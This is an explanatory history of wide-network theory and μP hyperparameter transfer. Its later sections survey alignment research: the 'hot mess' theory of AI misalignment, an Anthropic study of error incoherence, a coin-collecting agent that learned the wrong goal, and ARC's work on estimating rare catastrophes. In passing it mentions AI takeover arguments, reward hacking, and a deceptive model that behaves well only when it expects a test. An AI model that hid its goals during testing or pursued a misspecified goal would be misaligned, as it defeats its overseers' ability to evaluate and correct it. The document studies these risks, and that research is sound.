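BERT-large, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, has about 350 million parameters. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million parameters, which took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. The transferred settings gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version, and raised accuracy on a test of logical inference from about 86% to 87%. The same small model also provided better settings for BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters.

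The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The researchers reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left 40 million parameters, and searched for settings on this small model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the full model. The table compares the result with a new run using GPT-3's original settings and with the figures OpenAI published in 2020. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose a sensible continuation. "Few-shot" means the model first saw some solved examples.

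| Test | 6.7 billion, transferred settings | 6.7 billion, new run with original settings | 6.7 billion, published | 13 billion, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 72.4% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

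The model with transferred settings performed about as well as the published one with twice as many parameters, although it did worse on few-shot LAMBADA. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of μP. The new model used relative position encodings, while the re-run of the original mistakenly used absolute ones, which the researchers discovered only afterwards. They also trained the new model with 32-bit numbers, because numerical problems repeatedly made its training diverge, while the older models used 16-bit ones. They lacked the resources to repeat the baseline in 32-bit. The GPT-3 test shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work very well. The translation and BERT tests are better evidence that μP was responsible, because copying settings failed there without it.

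Transfer works for learning rates, initial weight sizes and similar settings, but not for settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, whose best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. For language models, the researchers suggested that the small model have a width of at least about 256 and train for at least 5,000 steps. The theory covers only changes of width, so the support for transfer across depth, batch size and length of training comes from experiments.

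They also pointed out that they couldn't explain why the method is useful. A small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's. If it were so wide that its outputs also matched, nobody would need to train the large model. Apparently the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the network's behaviour does, but the infinite-width theory doesn't explain why.

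### Which parts of μP matter

Two large studies have since found that engineers can get most of the benefit with fewer changes. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues trained tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion parameters at Google DeepMind. The team included Lechao Xiao, Roman Novak, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Jaehoon Lee and Jeffrey Pennington, who had all worked on Google's earlier theory of wide networks.

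They questioned the assumption that learned changes add up like n. This requires the changes to be strongly correlated with the signals, which the paper calls alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). They measured the correlation by comparing the size of a layer's output with the sizes of its weights and inputs, and expressed the ratio as a power of the width. An exponent of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means complete correlation. In a model of width 4,096, every layer started at 0.5, as expected for random weights. The exponent then rose and fell during training but never exceeded 0.8 in the ordinary blocks of neurons. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, an exponent of 0.8 gives a factor of about 780, compared with 64 for random weights and 4,096 for complete correlation.

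The correlations were therefore weaker than μP assumes. However, the best recipe Everett and colleagues found for Adam keeps the learning rates that follow from μP's assumption, which are constant for the embedding and fall as 1/n for the hidden and output layers. It leaves the initial output weights at their standard size, which is larger than in μP. This combination beat μP. It also contradicts Yang and Hu's conclusion that the standard parametrization can't learn features at infinite width. That conclusion depends on the correlation between the initial output weights and the changes in the last hidden layer, and Everett and colleagues showed that it doesn't follow if this correlation is weak.

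"Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers" reports that hyperparameters transfer across widths under every parametrization tested, including the neural tangent one, if each type of layer has its own learning rate. That rate is a tuned constant multiplied by the right power of the width, and engineers can tune the constants on small models. This result weakens Yang and Hu's argument that μP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer.

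Part of the performance difference between parametrizations was a numerical artifact caused by epsilon, a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In the mean-field parametrization, hidden-layer gradients shrink with width n as 1/n^1.5, a factor of about two million at a width of 16,384. The gradients can then become smaller than epsilon, and the weights almost stop changing. After Everett and colleagues corrected for this, parametrizations that are equivalent in theory also performed similarly in practice. They also proposed a version of Adam that doesn't need epsilon.

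Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the part of μP that contributes most to hyperparameter transfer. Both are at the University of Maryland, and Maissam Barkeshli is a physicist who also works at Meta. Their baseline was the standard parametrization with a single learning rate that falls as 1/n. With Adam, μP differs from this baseline in four ways: the embedding's learning rate, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. They tested all 16 parametrizations that combine these changes.

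The embedding's learning rate mattered by far the most. In the baseline it falls with width, which is unnecessary because the embedding doesn't add up n terms. When Kalra and Barkeshli kept it constant and changed nothing else, transfer worked about as well as under μP. When they made it fall with width under μP, training became unstable. The initial size of the output weights had almost no effect.

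Surprisingly, a layer can destabilize training by learning too slowly. Kalra and Barkeshli switched the embedding's learning rate partway through training to find out when this matters. Raising it early in a baseline run removed the instabilities. Lowering it early in a μP run slowed learning drastically, and the loss was still 0.1 to 0.2 higher at the end.

Kalra and Barkeshli recommend nearly the same fix as Everett and colleagues' best recipe, though the two groups approached the question differently. Both keep the 1/n rule for hidden layers and find the small initial output weights unnecessary. So the theory is right about the most important scaling, but engineers don't need all of μP. Kalra and Barkeshli's evidence is narrower, because they used one random seed per configuration, a single dataset, and models of fixed depth with at most about a billion parameters.

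Kalra and Barkeshli also point out that the derivation of μP assumes a fixed number of training steps as width goes to infinity, whereas companies train larger models for longer. When they gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, as is common for efficient training, most parametrizations approached nearly the same loss at large widths. In that setting, a good parametrization mainly makes it easier to find the right learning rate, rather than producing a much better model. Weight decay also made transfer less reliable there, and they don't yet know how to scale it.

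### Transfer to deeper networks

Large language models are usually deeper as well as wider than small ones, so engineers also want to transfer settings across depth. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. A parametrization for depth multiplies every block's output by a factor that shrinks with the number of layers L:

new total = old total + L^(−α) × (output of the block)

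The choice of α resembles the problem of adding up a neuron's inputs. The outputs of L random blocks partly cancel, so their sum grows like √L and an exponent of ½ is enough to control it. Learned changes can all point in the same direction, so their sum can grow like L. An exponent of 1 controls this sum at a fixed learning rate, while an exponent of ½ also requires the learning rate to fall as 1/√L.

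Yang and colleagues had preferred ½ in a 2023 paper on infinitely deep networks. They found that settings transfer well across depth if each block has a single layer, but saw fundamental limits for blocks with two or more, such as those in transformers. In 2025, Nolan Dey, Bin Claire Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Don't be lazy*. The group came from Cerebras, which makes AI computers, and several universities, and it included Boris Hanin, who had collaborated on Roberts and Yaida's book.

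They argued that an exponent of ½ brings back the problem of the neural tangent limit. The learning rate falls as the network gets deeper, so each layer changes less, until its effect on the output is almost linear in its weights. With an exponent of 1, every layer keeps changing enough to learn nonlinear features. They called this parametrization CompleteP, for complete feature learning.

In experiments with models of 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same as depth changed only under CompleteP. When depth increases from 2 layers to 128, CompleteP divides the output of each block by 64 and leaves the hidden layers' learning rate unchanged, whereas an exponent of ½ divides both by 8. At about 1.9 billion parameters, with both models in their best shape, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss. For models with 179 layers,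 it needed 34.4% less.

These results also affect the advice on a model's shape. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best width was about 100 times the depth, and many developers followed them. But deep models were at a disadvantage under the standard parametrization because their settings were wrong. With CompleteP, even a width of 10 times the depth came close to the best possible loss, which gives engineers more freedom to fit a model to their hardware. When the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the loss depended much less on the learning rate than it had in short runs of 300 million tokens. CompleteP still reached a lower loss than the other parametrizations when all reused the settings from the 2-layer model.

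### Adoption and Yang's safety aim

Microsoft released free software for μP with the 2022 paper, and several developers of openly available models have reported using the method. Cerebras trained some of its Cerebras-GPT models with μP in 2023. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM used scaling rules from Tensor Programs in 2024, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used a customized μP for its Falcon-H1 models in 2025. Other developers don't use it. Kalra and Barkeshli cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which instead tuned models of several sizes and fitted a formula to the best settings. Fitting such a formula takes many training runs, and it may fail outside the range of sizes tested. The leading American companies publish few details of their training methods, so outsiders can't tell how many use μP.

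After moving from Microsoft to xAI, Yang wrote on his homepage that he was aiming for a "Theory of Everything" for large-scale deep learning that would show the best way to scale networks and help guide work on safety and alignment. μP contributes substantially to the scaling goal. No safety application appears in the homepage's summaries of ten papers, which cover infinite-width limits, random matrices, training algorithms, tuning and depth.

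Hyperparameter transfer carries over training settings from a small model to a large one, but it does not let safety researchers test the small model in place of the large one. The method is worth using only because the two models behave differently. A developer who has tuned a 40-million-parameter model knows which learning rate to use for a 6.7-billion-parameter model, but still has to train the larger model to find out what it will do.

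## Where the theorists went, and a study of how models fail, 2022–2026

Greg Yang was one of at least five prominent theorists who left their old groups for companies that build very large language models. Two others, Jaehoon Lee and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, went to Anthropic. Lee joined in June 2024, according to Lee's homepage, after seven years at Google that ended with research on pretraining for the Gemini models. Sohl-Dickstein is best known for inventing diffusion models, the method behind many image generators. He still led a team at Google Brain in 2023, according to a biography from the machine learning conference ICLR. He was a research scientist at Anthropic by August 2025, when he gave the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025).

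Two more joined OpenAI. Roberts writes that he works there on the science of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The dblp page for Samuel S. Schoenholz lists OpenAI as the employer but gives no date or job. Bahri stayed at Google DeepMind and has also started applying machine learning to condensed matter physics. An undated entry for Jeffrey Pennington in The Org, a staff directory, lists Google too. The best evidence of where the other researchers went is their papers.

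| Researcher | Employer | Work from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Google Brain (2023), Anthropic (by August 2025) | BIG-bench (2022), how models fail (2026) |
| Yasaman Bahri | Google DeepMind (about 2024) | Deep learning theory, machine learning for physics and materials |
| Jeffrey Pennington | Google (2024) | Parametrizations, training language models on compressed text (2024) |
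| Samuel Schoenholz | OpenAI (undated) | Discovering materials with deep learning (2023) |
| Jaehoon Lee | Google DeepMind, Anthropic (from June 2024) | Pretraining, training instabilities, parametrizations (2023–2024) |
| Lechao Xiao | Google DeepMind (2024) | Parametrizations (2024) |
| Roman Novak | Google DeepMind (2024) | Parametrizations (2024) |
| Ethan Dyer | – | BIG-bench (2022) |
| Guy Gur-Ari | – | BIG-bench (2022) |
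| Dan Roberts | MIT and Sequoia Capital (2024), OpenAI (undated) | Removing layers from language models (2024), reinforcement learning |
| Sho Yaida | Meta (2023) | Scaling rules, transformers (2022–2023) |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft (until about 2023), xAI | Scaling width and depth |

Only one of the twelve, Sohl-Dickstein, clearly moved into alignment research. Lee, Pennington, Xiao, Novak, Roberts, Yaida and Yang worked mainly on how to train, scale or shrink models. Dyer and Gur-Ari measured what models can do. Bahri and Schoenholz turned at least partly to physics and materials.

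Lee is the hardest to classify, because Anthropic both studies safety and trains some of the strongest models, and Lee's homepage mentions only research in machine learning and AI. Lee co-wrote a 2023 paper on how easily people can persuade language models to give wrong answers to arithmetic problems, which is close to the older work on adversarial examples. The count also relies on published work, and companies keep much of their training research and some of their safety research private. The count leaves out Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who helped found Anthropic, because they worked on empirical scaling laws rather than the theory of wide networks.

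### Removing half of a model's layers

After the book and before joining OpenAI, Roberts co-wrote a paper that is a good example of the more common path. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) studied where a language model stores its knowledge by removing whole layers and checking which questions the model could still answer. Andrey Gromov and Kushal Tirumala worked at Meta, Roberts at MIT and the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and the other authors at Cisco and the AI company Zyphra.

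They expected this to work because of residual connections, through which each layer adds its contribution to a running total. Removing a few of many layers would hardly matter if their contributions were independent, but each contribution depends on the total from earlier layers. When someone removes a block of layers, the next layer gets the total from before the block instead of the one from after it. The damage should be small if the two totals are similar. It should also be smaller near the end of the network, where fewer later layers remain to pass the error on.

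Gromov and colleagues measured the distance between the two totals as the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so identical directions have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones 0.5. To remove n layers, they cut out the block of n layers with the smallest distance between its input and output, then joined the ends. They repaired the mismatch by training the model a little more on web text, a step they called healing. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor.

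They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers and then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came once they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Meta's Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, so it could lose almost 40 of them and still answer most of the questions it had answered before.

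Gromov and colleagues also tried an even simpler method, removing the deepest layers except the last without measuring any distances. Before healing, this worked much worse than choosing layers by distance, but afterwards it worked nearly as well. Healing therefore seems to repair the join rather than teach the model new facts. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) later examined how repair affects the choice of layers.

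The healed models' average loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where the test scores collapsed, so the loss could not be used to predict when an ability would vanish. Kaplan and colleagues had worried about the reverse in 2020, that a smooth improvement in loss could hide the arrival of new abilities.

The title also overstates how useless the deeper layers are. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, started falling as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers from the largest Llama 2 model. One possible reason was that small errors could build up in the long answers these tasks need. To check this, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat at first as they removed layers. They took this as initial evidence that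 the early layers store most of the knowledge and the deeper ones help with reasoning. The evidence is thin, since they tested only two reasoning tasks, on one model.

The paper has some connection to interpretability, because Gromov and colleagues suggested using layer removal to find where models store different kinds of knowledge. But its practical use is to make models smaller and cheaper, and its main text doesn't discuss alignment. The argument about a slowly changing total is in a physicist's style, but the paper doesn't use the 1/n expansion from Roberts and Yaida's book, and no step requires a wide network. The researchers thanked Yaida for suggesting a better way to heal the join.

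### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein took up alignment while still at Google. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) examines a common argument for why advanced AI might destroy humanity. According to this argument, people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and these machines will be extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal they have. The argument concludes that even a slightly wrong goal will end in disaster, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that has first taken control of the world's resources.

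Sohl-Dickstein objected to the middle step, which assumes that a very intelligent machine will also be very coherent, meaning that it consistently pursues one well-defined goal. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they were rarely pursuing some other goal, and their mistakes depended on small details of the wording or on the random seed. A more intelligent system is also usually more complex, which should make it harder to restrict all its behaviour to a single purpose. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

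He tested the idea with a survey of 14 acquaintances, including Ethan Dyer. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

The entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held separately for living things, institutions and machine learning models. The raters also considered the models much less coherent than living things of similar intelligence. But they disagreed widely about coherence, though their intelligence rankings were similar. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and admitted that an intelligent creature may only look less coherent because people find its goals harder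 to recognize.

His larger objection to the conclusion was that systems could become more dangerous even as they became less coherent. How effectively a system pursues a goal depends roughly on its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently puts 5 units behind its goal. A system with a capability of 100 that applies only a fifth is less coherent but puts 20 units behind its goal.

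Critics focused on this gap. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that the argument seems to need the extra premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent of the two. That premise is false, since people have wiped out many species despite being less coherent than simpler animals by the survey's measure. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Both objections are strong. The essay gives a reason to doubt one story about superintelligence, but little reason to expect that a superintelligent system would be harmless.

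Sohl-Dickstein ran the experiment partly because he thought the debate about AI risk needed measurements. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, where he had seen clever theories contradict one another for years because nobody had the data to rule any of them out, and he thought arguments about AI risk were in the same state. He thanked Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, for comments on drafts, so at least one of Google's theorists was discussing alignment with safety researchers by early 2023.

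### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the hypothesis in statistical terms. A model's behaviour can differ from what people want by a consistent amount, called bias, or by an unpredictable amount, called variance. Bias would dominate in the usual story about misaligned superintelligence, whereas variance would dominate under the hot mess theory. Three years later, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea experimentally. Alexander Hägele and Aryo Pradipta Gema did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program in the summer of 2025, and Sohl-Dickstein was the senior author.

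They used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Statisticians usually estimate the two parts by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and gave it the same task about 30 times, so the variance came from randomness in how it generates text. For some tests they also varied the sample questions in the prompt.

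The split is easiest to follow for programming, where tests check the model's code. A passed test scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, with 1 as the target. If the model passes a test in a share p of its runs, its average squared error on that test is 1 − p. Its average score is p, which is 1 − p below the target, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). The table applies this to three models, each evaluated on ten tests.

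| Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test in 20% of runs | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Fails each test in 2% of runs | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 98% |

The first two models make the same number of errors, but the first repeats its errors in every run. Dividing p(1 − p) by 1 − p leaves p, so for a single test the incoherence is the pass rate. For many tests, it is the chance that the model, having failed a test in one run, would pass it in another. A programmer can use it to judge whether trying again is worthwhile.

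The model in the last row makes a tenth as many errors as the one above it, yet it is more incoherent. A model can become both more reliable and more incoherent because the incoherence measure describes only the errors that remain.

### What Hägele and colleagues found

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. All of these write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

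| Test | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | The correct choice |
| MMLU | 5,700 general-knowledge questions | The correct choice |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems in real software | Code that passes all the tests |
| Model-written evaluations | Questions about shutdown, changed goals and similar subjects | The answer that safety researchers want |

For multiple-choice questions, they measured error with a formula based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. They asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models to state these probabilities, so that a model could express doubt instead of picking an answer at random. A second formula gave similar results.

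Hägele and colleagues mainly found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. They grouped the questions by average length of reasoning, from shortest to longest, and the share of error due to variance rose from each group to the next. This happened with all the models they tested and on every kind of task. On the safety questions, they also removed the answer choices and compared the meanings of the models' free replies, which varied more when the reasoning was longer. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a question about being disconnected almost every time they asked.

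Hard questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. In the programming tasks, this means that the failures in long attempts were spread over more of the tests instead of recurring on the same ones.

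The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate on all groups of questions. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but Hägele and colleagues called this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

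Unlike the natural variation in thinking length, letting a model think longer through its official settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers guessed that the extra thinking gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how the settings work.

Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same. For the numbers in the second row of the first table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the incoherence from 80% to 50%. This works for questions, but averaging can't undo an action an AI agent has already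 taken, such as deleting a database.

### A network that imitates an optimizer

They also built a small experiment to ask whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal well. The goal was to reach the lowest point of a smooth valley:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the valley, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. An ordinary program took small downhill steps of fixed length from 20,000 random starting points. Hägele and colleagues then trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. The models read and wrote the numbers digit by digit, as a language model would.

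In the test, each model started at 4,096 new points and took 2,048 steps, using its own predictions to choose each next step. Bias measured how far the end points lay from the minimum on average, and variance measured how widely they were scattered. Both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster, so larger models' errors were mostly variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

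This is the study's most direct test of the hot mess theory, but it isn't very close to the situation that worries alignment researchers. The training data came from a program that always pursued the right goal, so nothing in the data would have taught the models a different one. The small models' bias reflected a lack of skill, since they got stuck partway down the valley. The variance came from the different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeated attempts at one task. Here, repeated attempts from the same starting point would have ended at the same place, because the models always chose their most likely prediction.

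Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Bias can come from a model that departs from its training objective or from an objective that was wrong. Their tasks had clear and correct targets, which ruled out most of the second kind. As models get better at pursuing what they are trained for, a badly chosen objective could become the main source of error, so the researchers recommended more alignment research on reward hacking and on specifying goals correctly.

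### Objections and revisions

Most of the objections concerned the word "incoherence". In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic argued that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning, and that the conclusions depend on confusing the two. By this measure, a model that almost never errs can be extremely incoherent, as in the last row of the ten-test example, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The critic saw no reason to feel safer about a powerful system just because its few remaining errors were inconsistent. A system that hid its real goals during testing would also look harmless, regardless of how its errors were split.

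A commenter added that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, and a good writing assistant gives different ideas on different days. Counting all such variation as noise could make a very capable system look confused. This problem matters less for the tasks Hägele and colleagues used, which have one right answer, than for the open-ended behaviour they wanted to draw conclusions about.

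The critic also disputed a theoretical argument in the paper. Hägele and colleagues had pointed out that language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state by a rule, and that almost no such systems pursue a fixed goal. The critic's reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, was that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Training pushes a system towards useful behaviour rather than picking one at random, and companies put great effort into making models pursue long tasks reliably. This reply is convincing, because the rarity of a property among all possible systems is little guide to how often training produces it.

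Another commenter called the main result trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't automatically mean a larger share of variance. A task that a model always fails in the same way has an incoherence of zero. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question also removes most of the effect of difficulty, but it leaves another explanation open. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can plausibly support several. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of how the questions are built, even if it didn't make a model less consistent. The researchers observed the length of each attempt rather than setting it, so their data can't separate these possibilities.

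The measure also combines failures with different causes and remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for a fact that would have changed its decision. Or it may have all the information and weigh it badly. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision, or explicitly let the agent ask for more information, and see which failures disappear. If lost instructions explain most of the incoherence in long tasks, better memory might remove it, and researchers could infer little from the trend about intelligence or goals.

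One commenter defended the general approach. Some alignment researchers expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Such a model should fail consistently, because it would skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In one video game, for example, an agent trained to collect a coin had learned to run to the right instead. If advanced models fail inconsistently, that counts against this expectation. Even this commenter thought the study offered only "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems. That seems fair, since the strongest models in it dated from the first half of 2025 and the toy models were tiny.

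In reply, a member of the research team agreed with some of the criticism. They accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency". They said the team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other, although both matter for alignment. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promised to revise it.

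*The Hot Mess of AI* appeared at ICLR in 2026. The abstract on the conference's website still has the original term "incoherence", which later versions replace with "error-incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to a statement about errors only, added a paragraph on the limits of their method, and described the link with long tasks as their most robust finding. In the revised abstract, they still predict that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents and be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, though the new term only fixes the definition and adds no support for that prediction.

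### What carried over from the theory

None of the study's experiments uses a result about wide networks. Hägele and colleagues did not calculate a kernel, an initialization or a correction in powers of 1/n, and they took the split into bias and variance from ordinary statistics. They fitted separate power laws to bias and variance, following the measured scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues rather than a derivation. Averaging reduced variance both in this study and in Lee and colleagues' 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks, but averaging does that for any independent random errors.

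Sohl-Dickstein brought a way of working, which was to take a vague claim about intelligence, look for a quantity that could stand for it, and ask how that quantity changes as models grow. The valley experiment, like Gilmer and colleagues' two concentric spheres, was meant to give the researchers a problem simple enough that they would know the right answer everywhere. The spheres led to a proven bound, but Hägele and colleagues did not offer a theory of why variance should fall more slowly than bias. They thanked Andrew Saxe for discussing the results. Saxe's exact solutions for linear networks had started the work on dynamical isometry, but Hägele and colleagues' toy model still has no exact solution.

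## Infinite-width calculations in alignment research, 2019–2026

By 2021, some alignment researchers were discussing infinite-width networks on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. They could use the published results of theorists at Google and Facebook without working there. The approach appealed to them because calculating what a network will learn could let them anticipate misbehavior before it happened. The main reason for doubt, given in *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, was that the simplest infinite-width limit leaves a network's internal representations unchanged during training.

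### Predicting which goal a network learns

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), a summary of the theory for alignment researchers, states the hope most clearly. It was written in a training programme under the researcher John Wentworth and starts from the example of a video-game agent that was supposed to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fit the data equally well. Which goal the agent pursued depended on what its network tended to learn.

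The theory offers a formula for that inclination. For any set of inputs, the kernel gives every possible list of labels y a probability:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y + constant

Here K is the table of kernel values. Suppose two inputs have kernel values of 1 with themselves and 0.6 with each other. The formula then makes the labels 1 and 1 about 6.5 times as likely as 1 and −1, so a network that has learned the label 1 for the first input will tend to give the second input the same label. For the agent, one would take levels where the coin is somewhere else and compare the probability of the labels for going to the coin with that of the labels for going to the end.

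The post concluded that, unfortunately, this tells us "not too much" about alignment. In its toy example, the kernel's main patterns were sine waves, and nobody knows how to use sine waves to express a question like whether a network is deceptive. The sine waves came partly from the example's choice of inputs, which were evenly spaced on a line. The more serious problem is that the formula describes only outputs, and a deceptive network would give the right outputs whenever it expected a test.

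The formula also gave strange results. After publication, one of the writers trained a small ReLU network on five points and compared the learned curve with the kernel's predictions. Where the curve had a slight bump, the kernel's most probable value was about 3, far above the curve. At another place, the kernel's most probable value was on the wrong side. The writer suspected a mistake in their understanding of the theory or in the code, but no one in the thread established which.

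Commenters also disagreed about whether the missing feature learning matters. One side pointed out that a theory could predict a network's outputs perfectly without modeling any of the network's parts. The other replied that trained networks contain neurons that detect curves or dogs' noses, and that these clearly help with the task. The first argument is logically valid, but it requires a kernel that performs as well as a real network, and in Lee and colleagues' 2020 comparison the best finite networks beat the best kernels.

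No alignment method seems to have come out of the post. Jylin04's post about Roberts and Yaida's book linked to it, and so did *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, from October 2025. Researchers compute the empirical kernel from a real network's current weights. It changes during training, so it can reflect features the network has learned.

### Linearized networks and training data

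Data attribution aims to trace a model's output back to the training examples that most affected it. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to leave it out and retrain the model, but doing this for millions of examples takes far too much computation. For a linear model, a standard formula gives the effect without retraining, so *TRAK* (2023), by Park, Georgiev and colleagues, replaces a trained network with its linear approximation around the final weights. The features of this linear model are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, which also make up the neural tangent kernel. Random projections shorten these very long gradient vectors while roughly preserving their inner products. With a handful of trained models, TRAK matched methods that require training thousands.

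TRAK uses linearization from the theory but doesn't need infinite width. It linearizes the network around its trained weights, after the network has learned its features. Safety researchers could use it to find training documents that contributed to a harmful answer. But Anthropic's 2023 study of attribution in language models used influence functions, an older statistical technique, and there is little public evidence that safety teams rely on TRAK.

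### Why sampling misses rare catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has made the most serious attempt to build a safety method on calculations about wide random networks. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the purpose. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a model's response is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average output over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of catastrophe, and developers could train the model to minimize it. Trying random inputs is the obvious way to estimate this average, but it can easily miss rare catastrophes. If one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, a million trials have only a 0.1% chance of including one.

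Someone who understands how the system works may need fewer trials. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling the final output would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take about three million trials.

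ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred random inputs all give 1. Extrapolating from the sample would give an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information would use 1 for those hundred inputs and still use 0 for all the others. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but makes more sense for one that might behave well on every input its testers think of. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which someone has to supply to the estimator as an explanation.

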